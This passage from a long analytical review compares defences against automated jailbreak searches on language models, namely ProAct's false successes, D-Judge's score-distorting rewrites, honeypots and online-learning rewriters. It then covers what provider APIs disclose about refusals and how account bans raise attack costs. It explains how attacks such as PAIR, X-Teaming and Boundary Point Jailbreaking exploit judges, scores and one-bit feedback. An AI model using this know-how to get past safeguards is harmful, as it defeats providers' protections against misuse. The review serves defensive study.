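Zhao and colleagues tested the defence on six target models, using four sets of forbidden requests and four attacks. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, DAGR (a single-turn search that aims for varied prompts) and X-Teaming (in which several models plan and carry out an attack over a conversation). The defence's effect varied widely. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 57 to 1 per cent, while X-Teaming's success rate on AIR-Bench, a set based on regulations and company policies, fell only from 97 to 80 per cent.

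Zhao and colleagues took these rates from the attack programs' own reports. But ProAct is meant to fool those programs, which would then report false successes. The description of the metrics doesn't explain how the researchers separated these from real ones. If the published rates with ProAct include false successes, the true rates were lower.

### The same detector with and without deception

Some of ProAct's effect comes from recognising harmful requests, which an ordinary filter also does. The researchers also ran ProAct's analyser as a plain filter that returned a refusal, with GPT-4.1 mini as the target. Almost the only difference between this filter and ProAct is what the attacker receives after detection.

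| Attack | Requests | No defence | Detector sends a refusal | Detector sends a false success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGR | HarmBench | 86% | 57% | 46% |
| DAGR | AdvBench | 90% | 48% | 30% |
| DAGR | JailbreakBench | 88% | 65% | 36% |
| DAGR | AIR-Bench | 85% | 51% | 37% |
| X-Teaming | HarmBench | 77% | 60% | 18% |
| X-Teaming | AdvBench | 98% | 60% | 70% |
| X-Teaming | JailbreakBench | 94% | 66% | 67% |
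| X-Teaming | AIR-Bench | 96% | 78% | 71% |

The average success rate over the eight rows was 89 per cent with no defence, 61 per cent with refusals and 47 per cent with false successes. The detector alone accounted for about two-thirds of the full reduction, from 89 to 47 per cent.

Deception consistently hurt DAGR, by 11 to 29 points. Against X-Teaming it made a large difference only on HarmBench, and that row may belong to another model, because the HarmBench columns for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, look swapped in the paper's main results. There, PAIR succeeds against GPT-OSS on 58 per cent of HarmBench requests but no more than 7 per cent of any other set. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it succeeds on 4 per cent of HarmBench requests and at least 45 per cent of each other set.

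Deception did make a large difference on GPT-OSS in a larger test of 3,817 AIR-Bench requests. X-Teaming succeeded on 88.7 per cent with no defence, 86.6 per cent with the analyser alone and 29.7 per cent with ProAct. Compared with refusal alone, false successes therefore lowered the same attack's success rate by anywhere from nothing to almost 60 percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain why the two targets differ so much. The near-elimination of PAIR's successes is harder to interpret, because the only comparison that includes the analyser alone used GPT-OSS, where PAIR succeeded on just 2.2 per cent of requests to begin with.

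### The claim that refusals help the attacker

In an appendix to the revised paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals help an attacker, because they are accurate and the attacker uses them to improve the next attempt. As evidence, they report that PAIR's cumulative success rate against an input filter rose over five steps from 12 per cent to 26, 36, 80 and then 100 per cent.

The table's caption describes these as successful attacks. If the sample contains only attacks that eventually worked, the last figure must be 100 per cent, regardless of why they worked. In the main results, PAIR's success rate was at most 94 per cent on any target even without a defence, so a filter that let every attack through would be very surprising. The reported 88 per cent rejection rate for harmful queries at the first step has the same problem, since including attacks that never succeeded would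 have raised it.

Of the 100 successes, only 36 came in the first three steps, and 44 came at the fourth. If each request's chance of success had stayed the same at every attempt, no step would be expected to bring more successes than the one before it, and the first three should have brought at least 60. Something evidently improved the attacker's chances late in the search.

The refusals may explain the result, but so may a change in how the attacker model wrote after several turns, or the way the researchers chose the sample. The experiment had no arm in which the attacker ignored the refusals, and it didn't vary their wording. The Gemini experiment did compare an adaptive search with repeated first attempts, and the repeated first attempts worked better.

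### Stopping too soon

According to another appendix, most of ProAct's successful defences came from early stopping, in which the attacker's judge accepts a false reply and the search ends. The average share on AIR-Bench was 69 per cent according to the text, but the figures in the accompanying table average 74 per cent. The share was highest for X-Teaming, at 87 per cent, and lowest for DAGR, at 44 per cent.

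False successes would also stop an attacker who learned nothing at all from refusals. Suppose an attacker makes up to 20 independent retries, each with a 10 per cent chance of a harmful answer. With no defence, at least one works 88 per cent of the time. Now suppose the provider replaces every refusal with a false success that fools the judge 80 per cent of the time. On each attempt the attacker gets a real answer with probability 0.10 and stops at a false one with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The search then ends in a real answer only

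0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72) ≈ 12 per cent

of the time. This attacker used refusals only to decide whether to continue, and still lost almost everything.

ProAct's results show that attack programs depend on the verdict "refused" or "answered". They provide very little evidence about the value of an explained refusal to an attacker, because a false success would stop the search whether it replaced an explained refusal or a bare one.

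The example also shows how fragile the protection could be. An attacker who checked every apparent success, and kept searching whenever one proved empty, would be back at 88 per cent, but would have to check about seven false successes for each real one.

Zhao and colleagues ran the attacks with their original settings and report no test of an attacker that carried on in this way. They did compare two judges on 100 false replies, using a five-point scale of compliance. GPT-4.1 mini gave the replies an average of 4.80 and GPT-5, the stronger model, gave them 4.52, so GPT-5 would still have accepted most of them. A person who tried to use one of the replies would be harder to fool, because it contains nothing usable.

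### D-Judge's distorted scores

*D-Judge*, published in June 2026, tests a defence on an attacker that doesn't stop. The defence rewrites each of the target's replies to sound more harmful without changing its meaning. The attacker's judge then gives misleading scores, and the attacker model builds on the wrong attempts.

The rewriter is a small open model. To train it, the researchers collected about 18,000 moderately harmful replies and had a model write versions of each that sounded more and less harmful. Llama Guard scored the versions. The rewriter learned first to turn the milder wording into the stronger wording, and then to prefer the highest-scoring equivalent version. In use, a separate program checks that the original and rewritten replies imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

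The main test used 159 HarmBench requests, GPT-4o as the target and five multi-turn attacks. It also gave ProAct an independent trial.

| Attack | No defence | ProAct | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 72.9% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 43.4% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
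| Average | 58.3% | 42.4% | 8.6% |

ProAct did much worse here than in its own paper's best results, though all five attacks are multi-turn, the kind it had struggled with. The researchers applied their success check to the target's original reply at the point where each attack ended, to avoid counting an attack as successful merely because its judge was fooled. This is a clear improvement on relying on the attackers' own reports of success.

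But the design also favours D-Judge. The researchers rebuilt all five attacks around a common procedure in which the judge's score determines the next step. The results therefore apply to attacks guided by scores, and an attack that gave more weight to the text of the replies might be less affected.

The follow-up tests used X-Teaming, the attack that held up best.

| Change to the attack or defence | Success with D-Judge |
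|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| The judge knows that replies may have been rewritten | 17.0% |
| The attacker continues after a top score | 30.8% |
| The rewriter lowers the scores instead of raising them | 34.8% |

Without a defence, X-Teaming succeeded 73.0 per cent of the time (72.2 with the warned judge). Letting the attacker continue restored about 14 of the 56 percentage points it had lost to D-Judge. On these figures, early stopping accounts for roughly a quarter of D-Judge's effect on X-Teaming, and bad guidance for most of the rest. The version that lowers scores also supports this, since a reply that looks less harmful than it is gives an attacker no reason to stop.

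The 30.8 per cent success rate may be too low an estimate for a careful attacker. If the researchers still checked only the final reply, a search that obtained a harmful answer but continued and ended on a harmless one would count as a failure, even though a real attacker would have kept the harmful answer. D-Judge wouldn't have hidden that answer, because its rewriting preserves whatever information the target gave.

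A better judge also recovers much of the signal. Under a stricter four-point scoring scale, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6 to 6.4 per cent with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2 to 34.8 per cent with the newer GPT-5.4. *D-Judge* reports no run that combined the stronger judge with an attacker that continued.

The defence also worked on the single-turn searches discussed earlier, reducing PAIR's success rate on AdvBench requests from 64.0 to 30.0 per cent and TAP's from 80.2 to 36.0 per cent. The paper doesn't separate the effect of false scores on the choice of prompts from their effect on when the search stops.

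Replies that passed the check kept their meaning, so any reasons they gave for refusing should still have been there for the attacker model to read. Those reasons evidently didn't make up for the false scores. They might still help a search with accurate scores, but no version of the experiment tested this by removing the reasons and leaving the scores alone.

### Defences that prolong the search

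Other defences do the opposite of ProAct and try to keep the attacker busy. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) use four cooperating agents to delay an attacker with vague replies, offer suggestions that look useful but can't be acted on, and study the attacker's behaviour. They report that attack success fell by an average of 68.77 per cent compared with existing defences, and that the system remained effective against an attacker designed to adapt to it. Early stopping can't explain the drop in attack success, because the search continues.

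*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) adds follow-up questions to its decoy replies, so that an attacker spreading a request over several turns reveals more of what they want. *Snare* (2026) applies the idea to numerical searches such as GCG. On Llama 3 8B, the attack's own measure of progress improved quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to deceptive local minima, points where the attack hasn't worked but every small change looks worse.

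### A target that changes during the search

Accurate feedback can also mislead if the target changes after giving it. In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) put a small model in front of the target to rewrite incoming prompts. They first train the rewriter to turn disguised harmful requests back into plain ones, then train it further by rewarding it when the target refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well.

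The rewriter keeps learning while in use. When the target refuses a prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter so that the target is more likely to refuse similar ones. An attacker who makes a small change to a refused prompt therefore faces a slightly different system. Because a search sends many similar prompts in a row, the system also weakens any update that repeats the direction of earlier ones. This stops the rewriter from drifting too far towards a single attack.

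They ran five attacks against GPT-4o mini, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, but couldn't use one of them on GPT-4o mini because it needed access to the model's internals. They tested the defence with a fixed rewriter and with one that continued learning. PAIR's success rate against Llama 3, as classified by Llama Guard, fell from 98 per cent to 61 per cent with the fixed rewriter and 31 per cent with the learning one. The average over all 14 combinations of attack and target was 83 per cent without the defence, 51 per cent with the fixed rewriter and 32 per cent with the learning one.

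Continued learning also helped against two attacks that don't use feedback, so the last 19 points may come from the system getting better at recognising attacks rather than from breaking the feedback loop. The experiment shows that a defender can learn from the same refusals an attacker uses, but it can't show how much those refusals help the attacker, because it doesn't falsify or remove any of them.

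The system recognises refusals by looking for any of 208 phrases, so it also learns from mistaken refusals of harmless requests, which could make further mistakes more likely. Kaneko and colleagues guard against this by mixing in earlier training examples, both harmful and harmless. They measured quality by how predictable good answers to harmless questions were. On all three models, quality was slightly better than with no defence but slightly worse than with the fixed rewriter. Their test stream contained about one harmful request for every two harmless ones. A real service would receive a much smaller proportion of harmful requests, so mistakes would make up a larger share of its refusals.

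### Lying to the wrong person

A mistaken refusal matters more when the defence replaces it with a false answer, as the revised ProAct would have done for every refused legitimate request in the cyber-defence competition described earlier. After a plain refusal, the user could rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but they may instead spend hours trying to decode what looks like a complete answer in code.

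Zhao and colleagues reply that legitimate users won't normally see the false text. In the original version, the analyser takes a vote on each request and reconsiders it unless one side leads by at least two votes. The revised version acts only on refusals, so it never takes away an answer the user would otherwise have received. This is a reasonable defence of ProAct's usefulness, but it doesn't address the objection about honesty, which concerns people who would have been refused anyway and now receive a false answer.

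The ProAct paper's evidence that the defence does not affect ordinary users comes from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about things like length and format. The original paper found differences of at most two percentage points, and the revision reports identical scores with and without ProAct. Such instructions give a model little reason to refuse, so the defence may never have acted during the test, which would explain the identical scores.

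The paper's token counts suggest that ProAct sent no false replies on 100 harmless tasks from IFEval. It generated an average of 814 extra tokens (words or word fragments) per attack, but only 3.4 per IFEval task. A single false reply of typical length would have raised the IFEval average by about 8 tokens. A more informative test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous and count how many received false replies.

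D-Judge rewrites replies for everyone, which creates a different problem. Its effect on IFEval was also small, at most one percentage point. On MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended conversations, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and the score for writing fell from 9.65 to 8.25. The researchers consider the drop small and point out that MT-Bench may exaggerate it, since D-Judge is trained to change how models grade replies.

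They also defend the rewriting by arguing that it preserves meaning, but they define meaning narrowly. In one example, the original reply explains that some people download copyrighted material illegally and can face fines or jail. The rewrite contains the same facts and passes the automatic check, but it tells the reader to download the material illegally and accept the consequences. Human annotators evaluated 100 rewrites and judged that 90 per cent of those that passed the check gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. The annotators weren't asked whether a description had become an instruction, which a parent or teacher would surely notice.

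HoneyTrap's examples show how little can separate a harmless user from an attacker. The paper classes a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as harmless and says it will get a direct answer. Its example of an attack ends with a request for an article asserting that a president is an addict. Li and colleagues include 100 harmless conversations in their test set to measure false alarms, and report that the defence doesn't affect harmless queries. If the defence did mistake a journalist's request for an attack, the journalist would get vague, evasive material that looked like help.

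False successes could also mislead safety testers, who often use the same attacks and judges as attackers. A provider could switch the defence off for testers it knows, but those testers would then be measuring a different system from the one attackers face.

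## What deployed systems disclose and how they limit repeated attempts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish instructions for developers on handling blocked requests. The instructions describe what a developer's program receives through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. People who use the finished product see only what the developer passes on. Most of the documented replies include a category, and some add a severity level or a score. None shows which part of the request caused the block.

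Filters and models also refuse in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API returns a stop reason (a code for why the reply ended) when a safety classifier refuses, an error when the input fails a check, and ordinary text when the model refuses. An attacker using this API can therefore tell which layer refused without studying the wording. This may not help much, since the attacker model in the Gemini experiment had the same information and still did worse than simple repetition.

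### From fixed messages to scores

In August 2025 a developer posted an OpenAI error message for GPT-5 in a forum thread titled *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy*. The message mentioned a possible breach of the usage policy and suggested trying a different prompt, but it was a bare refusal because it gave no category of violation.

OpenAI has a more specific error code for cybersecurity, "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company monitors a customer's traffic and, when suspicious activity passes a threshold, temporarily withdraws access to the model and returns this error. The latest request may not be the cause, so an attacker learns only that something in the recent traffic looked suspicious. For a search that depends on comparing attempts, this is less useful than a bare refusal of each one.

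For some biology and cybersecurity requests, OpenAI runs an extra check that can delay a reply and then withhold it. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to narrow the request, focus on defence or safety, and leave out unnecessary detail. It adds that rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it. Everyone gets the same advice, so users can't learn from it what was wrong with a particular request.

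When Google's Gemini API blocks content, it returns an error with one of four codes, which Google's *Safety settings* lists as "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist". The "safety" code doesn't specify which kind of harm the filter found. Developers using AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, can also see the category of harm and how likely the filter rated it.

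Anthropic's API has become more informative about refusals. In October 2025, Anthropic gave developers an example that checked only for a stop reason. By June 2026, its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* listed three refusal categories, and the current list in its *Refusals and fallback* has five: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The API also returns an explanation with the category, but in the documented example it only restates the category, saying the request "could enable cyber harm", so this is still a category refusal. If a refusal doesn't fit a named category, the category and explanation fields are both empty.

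In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model usually answers the blocked request. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. That name can reveal the category of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If a developer has turned on the same feature in the API, an attack program that ignores the label will attribute another model's answers to Fable 5, which can make its judge's scores misleading.

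Microsoft's filters give more detail, returning an error that names the category responsible. An example from Microsoft Tech Community contains a fixed message and, for each category, such as hate, self-harm and sexual content, a separate result and severity level. If the developer has added a list of banned terms, the error also names the list that matched.

Google Cloud, which sells access to the same Gemini models, discloses the most. When an adjustable filter blocks a reply, the API returns numerical scores for the probability and severity of each kind of harm. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place, but its example has a score of 0.95422274. An attacker could use such scores much like the class scores that made image classifiers so much easier to attack.

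| System | What it returns for a blocked request | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, general error in August 2025 | Fixed message | Bare |
| OpenAI's extra checks | A delay, then possibly no content | Bare |
| Gemini API | Fixed message and one of four codes | Between bare and category |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity | Error code for the policy area | Category, but not always for one request |
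| Claude apps | Notice and the name of the substitute model | Category, indirectly |
| Claude API | Stop reason, usually with a category and a sentence | Category |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Fixed message, with a result and severity for each category | Category with severity |
| Google Cloud, adjustable filters | Code, with scores for each category | Category with scores |

The scores are of limited use to attackers because they come from filters that the developer controls. Google leaves these filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and returns no scores while they are off. A malicious developer could leave them off. Someone attacking another company's product could use the scores only if the product passed them on. For prompts that contain content Google always prohibits, the documented reply is a code without scores.

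Disclosing the category of a refusal probably doesn't help attackers much either. Anthropic's five categories could convey up to log₂5, or 2.3 bits, if all were equally likely, but someone who has just asked for malware can predict "cyber". A jailbreak flag is harder to predict because it shows whether the refusal was due to how the request was made or to its subject, which an attacker may not know.

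The same flag can confuse honest users. In a May 2025 forum thread, *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a developer described a program that had asked a question in Polish about ownership links between companies that share a credit risk. Azure's filter reported a jailbreak attempt and none of the usual harms. The program also gave the model retrieved documents to read, and the error didn't show whether the question or a document had triggered the flag. Anthropic's classifiers raise a similar problem because they check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Identifying the input that triggered the flag would help these users far more than giving a category.

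Anthropic lets developers read a summary of the model's reasoning but blocks requests for the reasoning itself. When a classifier stops a request before any output, there is no reasoning to read. A refusal that the model writes could still come with a summary, which is closer to the *AutoRAN* experiments, where hiding the reasoning made only a small difference. Classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, when a developer may already have received part of it. Anthropic asks developers to discard that part, but an attacker could keep it and have a judge score it.

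### Published rules on giving reasons

The wording of a model's own refusals depends on its training, and two of the providers have published the rules they train towards. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the rule from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026): Claude need not explain why it declines all or part of a task if it thinks silence prudent, but it should be open that it isn't helping. It also shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is its best.

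A refusal satisfies this rule with or without an explanation. A false success like those ProAct sends would be hard to reconcile with the rule if Claude wrote the reply itself. Because the rule lets the model judge whether to explain a refusal, two attempts at the same request may get different amounts of explanation.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the version published on 27 October (OpenAI, 2025), the model should follow instructions except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives whatever help the model can safely provide. Even if it gives no reason for withholding the rest, it might help an automated search by giving the search's judge a partial answer to score.

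In June 2026, AI researchers objected to a safeguard in Anthropic's new model Fable 5 that restricted help with developing frontier language models. Users couldn't see when the safeguard was operating. Anthropic then agreed to make it visible (Fortune, 2026). Flagged requests would openly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason each time.

A hidden safeguard gives an attacker even less information than one-bit feedback does. But it also prevents honest researchers from telling whether a disappointing answer comes from the model's limits or from a filter. Anthropic's change gave up some secrecy to fix that. The development of competing models is now one of the five categories in its API.

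### One-bit feedback was enough

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes a search that Davies and colleagues ran with one-bit feedback. The search defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries ($330) and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 ($210). The accounts were exempt from bans. The institute says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on standard accounts.

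Bare refusals can therefore make a search harder but can't prevent it. The institute explains that most earlier attack programs fail against such classifiers because they need confidence scores, written feedback or other richer information. It didn't run the same search with explained refusals, so its results don't show how many queries an explanation would have saved.

Each query cost at most a twentieth of a cent in fees, but expertise was a bigger obstacle. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The need for expertise protects against casual attackers for now, though probably less once someone writes a working program that others can copy.

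### Why a flagged query costs more

An attacker with an ordinary account has more to lose than the fee. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that when a security filter flags a query, the provider may slow down, suspend or close the account. A query that passes the filter has no such consequence. They therefore measure the cost of an attack as

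cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flag. The title alludes to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

In tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50 and 84 per cent of queries were flagged. The attack with the fewest queries used a median of 328, of which 244 were flagged. The researchers then designed attacks that cut flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, usually by sending more queries that the filter would pass. One version cut flags by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. Another cut flags by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. They estimate that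 such a trade is worthwhile only if a flag costs about a thousand times as much as an ordinary query.

Most jailbreak studies count only queries, which misses this difference. Menon and Cheng's discounted score also misses it because its penalty depends only on the total. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers so that readers can work out the cost themselves.

However, a model may refuse a request that no classifier flags, and a provider may flag a request as suspicious without blocking it. The consequences for the attacker depend on what the provider records, which the attacker may not be able to see.

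Billing does little to make flagged queries more expensive than others. Anthropic charges for refusals about biology, competing models and the extraction of reasoning, even when they arrive before any output, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. But it charges its normal rates, and a request without output usually costs less than an answered one. Refusals about cybersecurity and other harms are still free if they arrive before any output. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, so honest users rarely pay for requests refused by mistake.

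Account closures have a much larger effect. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a search's 660,000 queries are flagged and that the provider closes an account after 100 flags. The search then produces 330,000 flags and needs 3,300 accounts. Even at one dollar each, the accounts would cost ten times as much as the queries did.

The next table uses the same assumptions for searches of different lengths and shows what would happen if explained refusals reduced the number of queries. A thirtyfold reduction is about what Kaneko and Baldwin reported for reasoning traces.

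| Queries with bare refusals | Accounts needed | Accounts if explanations halve the queries | Accounts if explanations cut them thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000 | 3,300 | 1,650 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If explanations reduced queries only as much as visible reasoning did in *AutoRAN*, the longest search would still need about 2,900 to 3,100 accounts. Halving the queries would save 1,650 accounts, but someone with a single account still couldn't run the search. Someone who already controlled several thousand accounts could have run it with bare refusals. The saving matters most to attackers in between, especially when it lets a search finish on one account, as in the third row. In this example, account limits don't affect a search of 100 queries, with or without explanations.

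Explanations could also help the attacker avoid attempts that would fail, which would lower the share of queries that are flagged. If the total stayed at 660,000 queries but flags fell by the factors that Debenedetti and colleagues achieved with images, the search would need between about 450 and 2,200 accounts. This benefit would not appear in the total number of queries. The categories that providers return today probably have a much smaller effect.

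### Monitoring many requests and accounts

To limit a search this way, a provider has to recognise that many separate attempts are part of the same search. UK AISI recommends "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against its attack.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block that user instead of the whole organisation.

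This system relies heavily on developers. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them, and they don't carry over between its APIs or sessions. OpenAI also reminds developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If a developer doesn't, a blocked attacker can return under another identifier, and OpenAI may have to act against the whole organisation.

When OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it may block individual cybersecurity requests as well as limit access after repeated suspicious activity, presumably because it can't examine the traffic later. An attacker using such an account would learn whether an individual attempt was blocked, which is more useful than a delayed response to the account's overall activity.

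Anthropic counts refused requests towards its rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company is working on safeguards that consider "trust signals". Rate limits can considerably slow a search run from one account. At a hypothetical 50 requests a minute, one account would take about nine days to send 660,000 queries. If 3,300 accounts shared the search, each would send only 200 queries, and it could finish in four minutes. Rate limits would therefore barely slow an attacker with enough accounts to survive the bans.

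*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes networks of that size. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. One reseller ran over 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. New accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

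The 3,300 accounts in the example are about a sixth of that reseller's network, so banning each account might not stop a well-organised attacker. But the comparison probably makes a jailbreak search look easier than it would be. The distillation accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, and many of their prompts looked harmless when read alone. A jailbreak search keeps sending requests that classifiers are meant to catch, so it would lose accounts much faster.

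Repetition also makes a large search easier to detect. Anthropic linked accounts in one of the campaigns through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and detected another campaign while it was still running. It has since built tools to identify coordinated accounts and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Sharing matters because the resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so a single company may see only part of the pattern.

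Monitoring for repeated attempts has little evidence to use when a search is short. The successful attacks in *AutoRAN* took fewer than two queries on average, which is too few to reveal much of a pattern. If refusal explanations shortened a search from hundreds of attempts to a handful, they would also remove most of the evidence that monitoring relies on, and a provider would have to depend on stopping each attempt as it arrived.

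Stricter monitoring would also catch more legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards may flag defensive work and legitimate research, and says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier that its general safety system has blocked. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let security professionals apply for access with fewer restrictions. A provider could use the same arrangement to give vetted users fuller explanations of refusals, while sending everyone else only a category or a fixed message.
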